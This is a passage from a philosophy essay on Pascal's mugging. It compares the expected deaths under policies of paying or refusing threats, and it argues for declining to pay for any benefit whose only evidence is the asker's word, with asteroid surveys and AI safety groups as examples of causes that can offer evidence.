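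The two cases also differ in probability. The warlord's medicine would save five million children, and a quadrillion is 200 million times that number, so if the expected values are equal, the mugger's promise must be 200 million times less likely to come true than the warlord's. An ordinary probability threshold could explain why we treat the two offers differently. For a fair test, the mugger should offer to save five million children at the same odds as the warlord. People might still refuse him, but their refusal would be much harder to justify.

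### A policy of refusing threats

By expected value, refusing muggers is a worse policy than paying them when they threaten enough lives, even if paying encourages more mugging. So the simpler explanation, that we refuse in order to discourage mugging, doesn't justify refusing. Suppose someone who always pays receives 1,000 threats, while someone known to refuse receives only one. Each threat is against N lives and has a probability p of being genuine. If genuine muggers always spare their victims after payment, the payer loses 1,000 wallets and nobody dies. The refuser expects p × N deaths from her single threat, which is far worse if N is large enough.

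The result changes if payment is unreliable. Let q be the chance that a genuine mugger kills his victims even after you pay. The expected numbers of deaths are then

Always paying: 1,000 × q × p × N
Always refusing: 1 × p × N

Refusing leads to fewer deaths whenever q is above 1 in 1,000, however large N is and however small p is. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's mugger, provided the policy deters genuine muggers as well as swindlers. If it deters only swindlers, it saves people money but doesn't reduce the danger from genuine muggers.

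The policy of not giving in to threats can't explain Kaczmarek's pair of cases, though. His mugger makes an offer, so the policy gives us no reason to refuse him, although Kaczmarek would. The policy does seem to apply to the warlord, who is holding medicine for ransom, so it would lead us to refuse a deal that Kaczmarek would accept.

A broader and better policy is to decline to pay for any benefit when the only evidence for it is the word of the person asking. That excludes the mugger with his spell and the man in the pub with his story about the brewery. It also excludes the warlord, unless you have some evidence that she has the medicine and keeps her bargains. Kaczmarek concedes that the warlord might be lying and could dump the medicine in the ocean whether or not it snows.

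This policy only covers people who want your money, so it gives no guidance about a strange possibility you thought of yourself. A convinced fanatic will also point out that an unsupported claim might still be true. But the policy suits most real appeals for donations, because a donor can ask for evidence. An asteroid survey can publish its observations. An AI safety group can show its research and explain how it might prevent a disaster, though it can't yet show how much the research reduces the risk.
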